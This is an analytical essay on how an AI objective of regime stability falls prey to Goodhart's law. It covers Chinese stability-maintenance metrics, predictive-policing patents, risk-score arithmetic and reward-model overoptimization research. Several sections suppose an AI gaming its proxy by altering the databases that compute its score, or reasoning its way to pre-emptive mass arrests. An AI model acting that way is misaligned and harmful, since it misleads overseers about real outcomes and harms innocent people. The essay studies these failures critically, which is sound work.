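# Goodhart failures of an AI objective defined as regime stability

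## Stability as a goal and the measures that stand for it

A regime is stable when it stays in power. Most governments badly want stability, and some now buy AI systems to help maintain it by spotting crowds, scoring individuals as risks and forecasting unrest. These systems do not observe stability directly, but use measures expected to track it, such as protests per month or complaints per district. Optimizing such a measure hard enough can improve it while the regime becomes no safer, or even less safe. Economists and AI researchers call this kind of failure Goodhart's law.

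An AI with the objective "keep the regime stable" would face a severe form of Goodhart's problem, because a government learns for certain that it was unstable only when it falls. Until then, the government and any AI it uses have to rely on proxy measures. When those measures fail, the ruler gets a false picture of the regime's stability. The people may suffer more than the ruler does, since the quick ways to improve a stability score mostly act on them. Police can break up a gathering, a clerk can refuse a complaint, or a computer can put a name on a list.

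### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly, so they began to target the money supply. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country chose the total that had so far moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could explain some of the trouble, but the breakdowns looked worst for the totals that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he half-jokingly proposed a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

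Goodhart called the remark a throwaway line with no deeper analysis behind it. Most people now quote Marilyn Strathern's snappier 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version leaves out the regularity Goodhart was talking about, in which two things move together until somebody starts to interfere with one of them. On that reading, a protest count can be informative for thirty years and stop being informative once promotions begin to depend on it. Goodhart also noted that authorities who have set a target want to show that they have met it, and may hold back from stopping the people under them when they notice them manipulating the result. A ruler who has announced that order is improving has the same incentive to overlook manipulation.

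### Goal, measure and regulator

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) states the law formally. In a system with many possible states, the goal, G(s), is a number for how good state s is according to whoever is in charge, called the regulator. The regulator has incomplete knowledge and cannot act on G(s), so it acts on a measure, M(s). In the simplest case, it chooses a threshold c and allows only states where M(s) ≥ c. (For a protest count, where lower is better, M is the negative of the count.) A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing M causes the statistical relationship between G and M to collapse. For a stability objective, G is the regime's continued survival, and M is whatever number the AI has orders to raise or lower.

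The effect matters more under greater optimization pressure, which is how hard a system searches for actions or cases that score well on the measure. Software that compares thousands of possible interventions every night exerts far more pressure than an official who looks at a protest count once a year. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the subject especially important for AI because of this pressure. Another reason is that engineers train a neural network by improving a number, the cost function, so a measure is the target by definition, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out.

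The taxonomy has four kinds of failure. Garrabrant illustrates them with examples from basketball in *New paper*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit.

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, as when a scout who wants the best player takes the tallest stranger he can find.
- Extremal Goodhart: optimization reaches conditions in which the old link between measure and goal no longer holds, as with the tallest man on record, who at 8 feet 11 inches needed leg braces to walk.
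- Causal Goodhart: an action changes the measure without changing the goal, because it breaks or bypasses the causal link between them, which is the mistake of someone who takes up basketball in order to grow.
- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with goals of its own exploits the measure that someone else relies on, as aspiring professionals do when they lie about their height.

These kinds of failure often occur together. Telling them apart also requires saying who the regulator is, which is not obvious when a ruler acts through a machine. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes the grades in the grade book. The failure is causal if the teacher is the regulator, but adversarial if the teacher is an employee whom someone else judges by those grades. The same distinction applies between an AI that merely carries out the ruler's wishes and a provincial official who gives it data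 with his own career in mind.

Sensor tampering needs separate treatment from these four. It means altering the instruments or records that produce the measure, instead of the world they describe. Manheim and Garrabrant would class much of it as "metric manipulation", a causal failure in which the regulator sets the measure M and changes nothing else. However, if police block every road to the main square, the protest count falls but is still accurate, whereas deleting a protest from the database makes the count false. An auditor who compares the records with what happened in the square will catch the deletion but find nothing wrong with the count on the day of the roadblocks.

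An AI may be able to alter the instruments that measure its performance. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he observes only through the screen and changes only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, is made of the same stuff, and has no clean boundary between what she observes and what she acts on. An AI with access to police databases would be in Emmy's situation, because its actions could change the files used to compute its score.

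Goodhart effects vary in severity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between goal and measure, meaning how often the gap is very large. Intuitively, when the tail is long, the highest-scoring states score high mainly because the gap is large. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier paper's simplifying assumption that the goal and the gap are independent. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both have thin tails, but they construct an example in which over-optimization occurs when the goal has a thin tail and the gap a heavy one.

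Probably nobody can estimate that tail with confidence for protest counts and regime survival, because regimes fall too seldom. There is some reason to fear that it is long, since few observers in 1988 expected the communist governments of Eastern Europe to be all but gone two years later, and the ordinary signs of order had given little warning.

### What "stable" can mean

A measure of regime stability can be judged only once "regime" is defined, because the word covers things that can survive or fall separately. It can mean the leader, the group around the leader (such as a party, a family or an officer corps), or the institutions (the constitution, the offices and the rules for transferring power). In 2017 Zimbabwe's army forced out Robert Mugabe after 37 years in power, but his party went on governing. Mexico's ruling party lost the presidency in 2000 after 71 years, but the constitution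 stayed in force. In Peru in 1992, President Alberto Fujimori closed the congress and suspended the constitution, and he stayed in office.

So "the regime survived" is true of Zimbabwe in one sense and false in another, and the same is true of Peru. Whoever writes the objective has to choose a sense, which also determines whom the machine protects and from whom. An instruction that doesn't specify the sense has no definite goal (G), however precise its measure (M) is.

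Public order means few crimes and quiet streets. It differs from regime stability, since a coup can succeed on a quiet night and a government can last for decades in a country with a high murder rate. Official writing tends to treat the two as the same. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the magazine *Beijing Review*, cites a 12.8 per cent fall in criminal cases in 2025 as its evidence that AI is contributing to a safer and more harmonious China. One year's fall could reflect changes in what victims report or police record rather than the effect of the technology, and even a real fall in crime would be a poor predictor of who will govern in ten years.

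In China, the goal of stability and its measures merge in *weiwen*, or stability maintenance, the state's term for preventing and containing unrest. *Whither Weiwen?* (Kan, 2013) traces the language to Deng Xiaoping and to a *People's Daily* headline, "Stability above all", on the first anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Weiwen became an overriding national priority from the mid-2000s. Zhou Yongkang, who took charge of the Party's commission over police and courts in 2008, set up weiwen offices at all levels of government down to the township. Stability became a key criterion when superiors evaluated local officials, and under a "one-ballot veto" an official who failed on it could be punished despite an excellent economic record. A saying of the time was "zero incident demonstrates ability". In 2012, planned spending on public security was 700 billion yuan, more than the defence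 budget of 670 billion.

The merger has since reached AI policy. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how China's Comprehensive National Security Concept combines political, economic, technological and social risks in a single security system. Within that system, "AI safety" means preserving social stability and regime security more than protecting users.

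Kan concluded that meaningful change to weiwen would require reforming how the state defines and measures successful governance. Kan was writing about human officials, before AI could plausibly replace them, but this is also the right starting point for AI.

### The available measures

The obvious measure of stability is a count of incidents, meaning public acts of discontent such as protests, strikes or riots, whether or not anyone records them. China's authorities use the phrase "mass incidents", and scholars of protest build similar counts from news reports. Kan gives figures of about 87,000 for 2005, 124,000 for 2008 and, by one estimate, over 280,000 for 2009. The figures don't show how much of the last jump came from more unrest and how much from a wider definition or better counting. If they are roughly right, incidents more than tripled in four years while the Party stayed in power.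 A plain count also gives a strike over unpaid wages the same weight as a march on the capital, and it leaves out grievances that people don't express in public.

Chinese citizens can petition officials with a complaint and, if dissatisfied, take it to a higher level. For a time, the central authorities ranked localities by these petitions. The count excludes people who have given up on the state, so it can fall because people's problems have ended or because they no longer expect an answer. According to China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026), a review of recent Chinese patents, petitioners often spend years in a system that rarely produces results, and some turn to increasingly desperate acts. The authorities have long treated this as a problem of public order.

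Online sentiment is cheaper to collect and changes by the hour. China Media Project describes a patent in which a Shenzhen company proposes to monitor social media for "negative sentiment" with a version of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable language model. The patent mainly concerns natural disasters and urban infrastructure, but the same design would also work for political unrest. Ryan and colleagues report that the Chinese government is developing, and in some cases already testing, sentiment analysis in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The stated purpose is to monitor and control communication in those languages. The measure leaves out opinions people don't post, as well as posts the state's own censors have removed. Ryan and colleagues found that automated censorship in China now deletes banned material within seconds.

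Some measures score individuals rather than places or months. One patent that China Media Project examined, from the Southwestern University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing, rates petitioners as high risk if they have spread inflammatory comments online more than three times in a month, have had no steady job for over a year, have no social security, are homeless, or reportedly have not left the house for a week or more. Another, from Guizhou Normal University, would predict incidents from reports of a person's personality traits, long-term emotional states and "degree of exposure to negative cultural influences", but does not specify how to collect data on those influences. Several of these criteria pick out poverty and isolation without accounting for their causes. China Media Project notes that Guizhou's list includes tense family relationships, with no clear allowance for someone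 who lives with an abusive parent or spouse. The criteria would also miss the people best placed to end a regime, such as a general planning a coup, who has a steady job and a pension and does not post about the plan online.

Such flags had consequences in Xinjiang years ago. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked Chinese bulletins on the daily use of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a mass-surveillance and predictive-policing program. One bulletin, dated 25 June 2017, records that the system had flagged 24,412 "suspicious" persons in part of southern Xinjiang over the preceding six days. The Irish Times' *China Cables*, part of the same investigation, reported that the authorities judged that almost everyone the algorithms flagged merited detention or internment. This high rate of agreement is not evidence that the flags were accurate, because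 it would also occur if officials seldom questioned them.

*Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) reports that Meng Jianzhu, then China's security chief, briefed members of the Party's top leadership on using AI to predict threats to social order. More recently, according to China Media Project, the Fujian Police Academy proposed a system that would use sound sensors, cameras and official reports to alert police when a growing crowd could become a mass incident. If the system missed an incident, it would review the recordings to improve. The account mentions no similar correction for false alarms, and a system that learned only from its misses would gradually flag more. Purchases are going ahead. A Financial Times investigation, relayed by The Insider (2026), studied twelve tenders for AI upgrades to existing cameras, with budgets of just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per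 district. The newest products can alert police to crowds, erratic driving and signs of suicidal behaviour.

A forecast of this kind concerns gatherings, which are quite different from the fall of a government. Acting on the forecast also prevents a test of its accuracy, because police who disperse a crowd in response to an alert never find out whether it would have turned into a protest.

Political scientists routinely compare regimes by years survived. This measure does not show how much longer a regime will last, although it seems to avoid these objections because survival is the goal itself. In 1988 the Soviet system had lasted seventy years, and it collapsed three years later. A regime also falls only once, so an AI trained on this measure would get its one informative data point too late to use it.

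The measures that arrive soon enough to guide decisions, such as crowd alerts and sentiment, are only distantly related to the regime's survival, and the most closely related measure arrives last. Anybody who builds an AI to keep a regime stable will be under pressure to use the fast measures, because a system that improves by feedback needs plenty of it.

China already sets numerical targets for AI products. Ryan and colleagues describe how standards from a committee called TC260 turn political priorities into measurable obligations for every major AI provider. Under a 2025 standard, providers must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or undesirable". They must also hand-check at least 4,000 items from each body of training data, reach a pass rate of 96 per cent, and test the model against a bank of at least 2,000 questions in 31 categories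 of risk. These targets are meant to serve political control, but they measure how a data set and a model perform on a sample and a list of questions.

### From grievance to score

Most of these measures hang on the same chain of events. Someone has a grievance. Some grievances lead to an incident. Some incidents lead to a report, meaning a record that reaches the body keeping the score. And the reports add up to a score:

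grievance → incident → report → score

An invented province makes the chain easier to follow. It has one million adults, and every year 1,000 serious grievances arise among them: a seized field, a year's unpaid wages, a relative beaten in custody. One in ten becomes an incident, which makes 100 incidents. Local officials report 90 per cent of incidents to the capital, so the score records 90. In symbols, with N for the number of grievances, p for the share that become incidents and r for the share of incidents that officials report,

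M = N × p × r = 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 90.

The score is a reasonable measure as long as p and r stay constant. If 200 more people lose their land, it rises by 18, and a minister who has never visited the province learns that something is wrong there. The central bankers Goodhart described had observed the same kind of regularity when they chose their targets.

Suppose that the minister orders an AI to halve the score. The score would be 45 if grievances fell to 500, if there were still 1,000 grievances but only 5 per cent of them led to an incident, or if there were still 100 incidents but officials reported only 45 per cent of them. A system guided only by M has no reason to prefer one of these outcomes to another and will tend towards whichever is easiest to bring about, even though they are very different for the people who live in the province.

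The formula does not include G. The chain begins with grievances on the assumption that they are what endangers the regime, and no later step tests that assumption. A plot among officers of the local garrison, for example, would leave all three factors unchanged. The figures are round and invented, and a riot and a sit-in each count as one incident. Real reporting rates are hard to obtain because anyone who could count the unreported incidents would already have a better measure.

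### What kind of evidence exists

No publicly documented AI system appears to have both regime stability as its objective and the authority to act on it. This is weak evidence that none exists, since security ministries do not disclose such systems.

Rinaldi and Mei's RAND study, *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (2026), gives the broadest view of where China is heading. They find that the Party increasingly relies on AI to manage threats to regime security, which they regard as a workaround for a fragmented bureaucracy that Xi Jinping has not unified. They warn that this may create new vulnerabilities as it tries to remove old ones. Here AI serves a stability goal that people still control. In Xinjiang, Human Rights Watch (2020) concluded from a leaked list of over 2,000 detainees that the platform had apparently flagged them and that officials then evaluated them. People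 therefore made the formal decision, though they may have added little to it.

The censorship software that Ryan and colleagues describe comes closest to an AI that acts by itself, because it finds and deletes posts without waiting for anyone. But their review of more than 100 job postings showed that companies still depend on human reviewers for political and cultural judgement. The software's task of removing banned content is also much narrower than keeping a government in power.

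More ambitious designs are mostly still plans. China Media Project leaves open whether all the systems described in the patents will be fully deployed. Geedge Networks, a company that sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship software, has worked on profiling citizens from telecommunications, social media and location data to identify future dissidents. The work appears to be at the research stage, according to Business Standard's *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk*, and American export controls on advanced chips seem to have slowed it. NDTV Profit's *China Explores AI To Predict Potential Dissenters, Leaked Documents Show* adds that there is no evidence it has been deployed.

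The case that a stability objective would fail in Goodhart's ways therefore rests on other evidence, from theory and from human bureaucracies. Theory can show that a failure follows from certain assumptions, and sometimes how large it would be, but not that a given ministry meets those assumptions. Human bureaucracies are the closest real cases, because states have given officials stability targets for decades and scholars have studied what the officials did. The comparison could overstate or understate the risk from an AI. Officials fear for their careers and may be corrupt, and an AI need not share either trait. But fatigue, shame and knowledge of what the target was for also restrain officials, and an AI may lack those restraints.

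Researchers can also observe and reproduce the behaviour of current AI systems under imperfect objectives. This is the only direct evidence about machines, but it comes from tasks such as games, programming and simulated office work, and how far it applies to governing a province is a matter of judgement.

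## Errors in the measure: acting on the highest risk scores

A ministry that gives every district a risk score will usually send its police to the districts with the highest scores. Some of those districts are dangerous to the regime, but others are there because a clerk counted the same march twice or the software mistook a football crowd for a protest. Errors may cancel out across the whole country, but scores that are too high are overrepresented at the top of the list, which is an example of regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four kinds of Goodhart failure, since any inexact measure diverges from the goal at extreme values.

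### How far to discount a high score

The simplest model is M = G + ε, where M is the risk score, G is the true danger that a district or person poses to the regime's survival, and ε is the error. Higher values here mean more danger, not more stability, so a ruler choosing where to act wants to find the cases with a high G.

Let G and ε be independent normal variables with mean zero and variances σG² and σε². Because the error has nothing to do with the danger, the covariance of G and M is simply σG². The variance of M is σG² + σε². For normal variables, the expected value of G given M is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of M. For a score of m, therefore,

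E[G | M = m] = m × σG² / (σG² + σε²).

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in danger. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and a district scoring 4 has an expected true value of 2. If both variances are 1, 19 in 20 such districts would have a true value between about 0.6 and 3.4.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and points out that if nothing else went wrong, a higher score would always mean a higher expected value of the goal. So the ministry is right to start with the top district, but it should expect a 2 rather than prepare for a 4. In the paper's experiments with language models, the value of the goal rose and then fell, which the paper attributes mainly to extremal Goodhart.

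Demski and Garrabrant remark that regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat, because the regulator can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to discount each score. But the discount depends on the error variance σε², which differs between districts and can't be estimated without knowing the true danger in a good number of them. Suppose σG² is 1 everywhere, district A scores 4 with an error variance of 1, and district B scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25. The expected danger is 2 in A and 2.4 in B, so B should come first. Ranking by raw score puts A first, and in general it favours the districts with the worst data.

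### A rare threat in a province of a million

Errors do more damage when the target is rare. Suppose that 100 of the example province's one million adults are plotting against the regime, and that a test catches 99 per cent of plotters (its sensitivity) and clears 99 per cent of everybody else (its specificity). It flags 99 plotters and 1 per cent of the other 999,900 adults, which is 9,999 people. The ministry could truthfully call the test 99 per cent accurate, but only about 1 per cent of the 10,098 people it flags are plotters.

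This base-rate problem occurs even when no one is optimizing a measure, as when a hospital screens healthy people for a rare disease.

Selecting the top scores adds to the problem. If the AI scores everyone afresh each month and the police act on anybody who crosses the line in any month, they are acting on the highest of each person's twelve scores for the year. If the errors are new each time, the chance that an innocent person crosses at least once in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or 11.4 per cent. About 114,000 innocent people would be flagged, with still only 100 plotters to find. If the same errors recur every month, later rounds flag hardly anybody new, but they don't clear the people already flagged.

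### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, base a political argument on this arithmetic. Any system that predicts threats needs a cut-off above which a person counts as risky. Lowering it catches more challengers but also flags more innocent people, which creates grievances and overloads the security services with alerts, while raising it to spare the innocent misses more real opponents. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They argue that better AI can shift this trade-off but not remove it, because threats are rare, citizens adapt and officials distort the data. They expect governments to swing between the two errors, tightening at sensitive moments and then abruptly loosening, a cycle they call "threshold whiplash".

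The main example is China's Health Code, the colour-coded status that decided during the pandemic whether a person could travel or even leave home. Sensitive screening turned some people's codes red by mistake and put them in quarantine, with no clear explanation or workable appeal. After protests across the country in November 2022, Beijing dropped many of the controls on 7 December. This single case fits the argument awkwardly, since the code screened for infection and Beijing loosened the controls partly because of economic strain. In Henan that year, officials also reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest, which was deliberate abuse, not statistical error.

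Anastasopoulos and Lian also go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, about half of the people flagged in the example province would be plotters. It may well be impossible to build such a test from the data a state can collect, but showing that would take evidence about people and data, not just arithmetic. They concede that AI works much better when the police already have a suspect. If an investigation had narrowed the field to 1,000 people, including all 100 plotters, the original test would flag 99 plotters and 9 others.

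The dilemma also depends on false alarms harming the ruler. The province's test flags 101 innocent people for every plotter. A ruler who thinks missing one plotter is more than 101 times as bad as detaining one innocent person will consider the test worth using, and may want an even lower cut-off. Much therefore depends on how much the backlash from mass arrests harms the ruler. An AI whose only objective is to miss no threats gives no weight to the harm done to innocent people.

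### A second check

Testing the flagged people again would remove most of the false positives if the second test were as accurate as the first and made its errors independently. It would keep 98 of the 99 plotters and only 100 of the 9,999 innocent people, raising the share of plotters among those flagged from 1 per cent to about half. A third such test would raise it to about 99 per cent.

The benefit of a second test depends on its errors being independent of the first test's. If the second test repeats 90 per cent of the first one's false alarms, about 9,000 innocent people stay on the list and the share of plotters is still about 1 per cent. Even if it repeats 10 per cent of them, the share rises to only 9 per cent.

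Evidence suggests that AI models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to give the same wrong answers, and that the overlap is substantially higher among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models used as graders repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, so passing cases from one kind of model to the other gained little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one of the models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. These studies used exams and grading tasks, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent for political risk scores. Two programs that read the same police file would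 have an extra reason to make the same errors, since any mistake in the file would mislead both.

A human reviewer might do better. Anastasopoulos and Lian object that human verification creates a bottleneck, but the size of the bottleneck depends on what the reviewer does. Reading 10,098 files for an hour each would occupy about six officers for a year, which a province could easily staff. But an hour with the file is hardly an independent check, and a week of fresh inquiries into each person would occupy more than 200 officers for a year. Reviewers can also defer to the machine's score.

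### When a stricter cut-off stops helping

A ministry could instead raise the cut-off and act only on the highest scores. Whether that works depends on how often the system makes very large errors.

Suppose the province's test produces a score with normal errors of standard deviation 1, and plotters score 4.65 points higher on average than everyone else. A cut-off of 2.33 then gives the 99 per cent rates used above. Now suppose that one file in 1,000 is corrupt, perhaps because the system has merged two people with the same name, and that a corrupt file always gets an enormous score.

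| Cut-off | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged, clean files | Share who are plotters | Innocent people flagged, some files corrupt | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 10,989 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 74 | 32 | 70% | 1,032 | 7% |
| 6 | 9 | 0 | nearly 100% | 1,000 | 0.9% |

When all the files are clean, a stricter cut-off makes the list far more accurate but misses most of the plotters. When some files are corrupt, the share of plotters on the list rises to 7 per cent as the cut-off gets stricter, then falls. At a cut-off of 6, 1,000 of the 1,009 people on the list are there because of corrupt files. At 7, the list contains on average fewer than one plotter with a clean file and is close to a random sample of the province.

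El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for several error distributions. When the goal has a maximum and the error is exponential, selection improves the goal up to a point, after which further selection is useless (the weak form of Goodhart's law). When the error instead follows a power law, which makes huge errors much more frequent, the goal improves, then drops sharply (the strong form), and finally returns to where it would have been with no selection.

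They also give a rough limit on how selective a regulator can safely be when errors have such thick tails. If the measure and the goal correlate at 0.9, which is high by social science standards, selecting fewer than the top 49 per cent is unsafe. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent, roughly what the province's test does, requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits don't apply in every case. In one example where the goal also had a thick tail, the harm began only when selection reached about one case in four million. Where the error's tail was thinner than the goal's, the measure stayed excellent under any amount of selection.

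Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find a similar division in language model training. If the error is independent of the goal and its tail is heavy enough, extreme selection does no better than no selection. If the tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the gain grows without limit. They examined two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) adds that, for one class of heavy-tailed rewards, picking the best of a limited number of candidates avoids the severe form of the failure.

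There is also a case in which over-optimizing is benign. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the term when the correlation between measure and goal among the top cases shrinks towards zero but the goal itself keeps improving. Normal errors produce this, so the formula for districts describes a benign case. (They define the strong form by the goal sinking to its minimum, where the 2024 paper used a negative correlation.)

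Their results for normal variables allow the error to depend on the goal. If the two have covariance c, the line relating expected danger to score has slope (σG² + c) / (σG² + σε² + 2c). They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the slope positive. Otherwise it can be negative. If σG² is 1, σε² is 4 and c is −1.5, the slope is −0.25, and a person who scores 4 has an expected danger of −1, which is below average. This happens when the error raises scores mainly for harmless people. The system in the Chongqing patent for rating petitioners could plausibly work this way, since it counts homelessness towards high risk and homeless people can seldom bring down a government. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with heavy tails such dependence can make the outcome arbitrarily bad, even when the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

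Nobody seems to have measured whether the errors in political risk scores are heavy-tailed. Merged identities and mistyped records are reasons to expect that they are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that an algorithm may produce heavy-tailed errors by itself if it changes its surroundings and then takes its data from them.

### Signs in the data, and who pays

Under regressional Goodhart, very high scores tend to fall at the next measurement, which is easy to mistake for success. The district that scored 4 had an expected danger of 2. If its danger stays the same and next month's error is independent of this month's, its expected score next month is also 2, with or without intervention. If the ministry has sent in police, it will probably conclude that they halved the risk. An analyst should therefore check how scores changed in high-scoring districts where police were not sent.

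For individuals, the useful figure is the share of flagged people in each score band who turn out to be real threats. If that share levels off or falls in the highest bands, the errors probably have a heavy tail or depend on who the person is. The judgement has to be made by somebody who has not seen the scores, and some flagged people have to remain free long enough for it to be meaningful. If the police detain everyone on the list, people who were never going to do anything cannot be told apart in the records from threats that were averted.

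For the ruler, these errors waste police time and leave plotters undetected. The 9,999 innocent people face interrogation, detention, or the loss of a job or passport, and they may have no way to learn their score or dispute it. If the system counts an earlier flag as a sign of risk, a person whom the police wrongly pick up this year also starts next year with a higher score.

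## Pushing the measure to extremes: pre-emptive escalation

A stability measure with no random error can still mislead a government that pushes it far enough, a problem called extremal Goodhart. Suppose that for twenty years, whenever the police in a province detained a few organisers, the protest count fell and nothing worse followed. An AI that learns this pattern may infer that detaining a thousand people would work even better. But nobody has tried that, so the records don't show what would happen.

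### Beyond the range of the data

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of the failure. In "model insufficiency", the true relationship is the same everywhere, but the regulator's model is too simple. A straight line can fit a gentle curve well over a short stretch but not over a long one, because terms that hardly matter inside the observed range grow large outside it.

The other form is a relationship that changes beyond a threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant call it "change in regime", a statistical term for a change in the process that generates the data, which has nothing to do with a change of government. Their simple model has a threshold a:

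G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

A regulator who has seen only values below a can know x exactly and still know nothing about y. One example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Another is the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

A protest count probably has a threshold of this kind near zero. A fall from 100 incidents to 80 is decent evidence that people have fewer grievances if protest is fairly safe, but a count of zero where any protest is dangerous may show only that people are afraid. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the economist Timur Kuran's idea of preference falsification, in which citizens with private grievances feign loyalty, so measures of compliance mislead the ruler.

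A more flexible model can fix model insufficiency if the curve appears somewhere in the data. But if the relationship jumps at a threshold, no amount of data from below the threshold can show how large the jump will be.

Gao and colleagues measured this kind of failure in language models in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for the true goal. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained smaller reward models to serve as the measure. In one set of tests a language model wrote n answers and kept the one with the highest measured score. The gold score followed the formula

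R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. The formula, fitted on values of n up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline set in later.

The paper illustrates the cause with answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length and keeps favouring it after extra words stop helping. The experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation, and its "true" score, the gold score, was itself produced by a program. Still, the experimenters could find where that score peaked only because they could see it, and a ministry has no equivalent score for regime survival.

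### Why a survival objective favours striking first

Preventive repression means coercing people because they might act, before they do. An AI with the objective of regime survival can arrive at it by simple arithmetic.

Suppose a crowd is gathering in the capital of the example province. The AI puts the chance of an uprising at 1 per cent and the regime's loss from one at 10,000. Arresting the whole crowd would mean a loss of 20, mostly in police time. The expected loss from waiting is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so arrest looks better by 80. On these figures, the AI would order arrests whenever the chance of an uprising exceeded 0.2 per cent, even if the crowd would go home peacefully nearly 499 times in 500.

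An objective under which the regime's loss of power is enormously and permanently bad is enough to lead the AI to this result, even if it has no hostility to the crowd.

Suppose that mass arrest adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a later uprising, because the people arrested have families, workmates and friends. The total expected loss from arrest is then 20 + 0.02 × 10,000 = 220, more than twice the expected loss of 100 from waiting. If b is the added risk, the two options break even when 20 + 10,000b = 100, or b = 0.8 percentage points. Above that, the arrests make the regime less safe than waiting would.

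The AI can't tell from records of milder repression which side of 0.8 the province is on. Suppose the police have never arrested more than 10 people at once, the crowd numbers 1,000, and the backlash grows with the square of the number arrested. Ten arrests would add 0.0002 percentage points of risk, or two chances in a million, which is too small for any province to detect. Even if the AI knew that figure exactly, a straight-line model would multiply it by 100 to predict the backlash from arresting all 1,000 people. That gives 0.02 points and a total cost of 22, when the correct total is 220. If the backlash instead starts at a threshold, perhaps because arrests anger everyone once most people know someone in jail, the small rounds of arrests would show no backlash.

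An AI could also overestimate the backlash and be too lenient for the ruler's purposes. But overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out when the AI searches many possible actions for the one with the smallest downside, because underestimating an action's backlash makes the AI more likely to choose it.

A longer horizon makes the mistake bigger. Suppose each future year in power is worth 500 to the ruler, without discounting, and the ruler loses all of them in an uprising. The figures above then correspond to a ruler who looks 20 years ahead.

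| | 20 years ahead | 100 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an uprising | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting | 100 | 500 |
| Cost of arrest, ignoring backlash | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of arrest, with 2 points of backlash | 220 | 1,020 |
| Chance of uprising above which arrest looks right | 0.2% | 0.04% |

With the longer horizon, the apparent gain from arrest rises from 80 to 480 and the real loss from 120 to 520. A short horizon does not solve the problem, because a score based on this month's incidents leaves out a backlash that comes next year.

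Repeated arrests increase the risk further. Suppose a crowd gathers every month, arrests always stop it, and each round of arrests raises the chance that any later crowd will become an uprising by 2 percentage points. After twelve rounds, that chance is 25 per cent for the next crowd. The AI now compares 20 with 2,500, so the case for arrest looks stronger than ever, and all twelve rounds have worked. But the regime is exposed to the accumulated risk once the police cannot make the arrests, perhaps because crowds have formed in ten cities at once or because the officers refuse.

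### Whether repression lowers or raises dissent

The 2-point backlash is an assumption. It is hard to test on real cases because governments repress where they expect trouble, so repression and dissent would occur together even if repression worked perfectly. The more convincing studies use places where the severity of repression varied almost by accident, but their findings conflict.

In a 2009 study, the political scientist Jason Lyall matched villages in Chechnya that Russian artillery had shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that had not been shelled. He argued that the shelling was close to random. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Backlash in this case seems to have been weaker than fear or disruption, at least over the period he studied.

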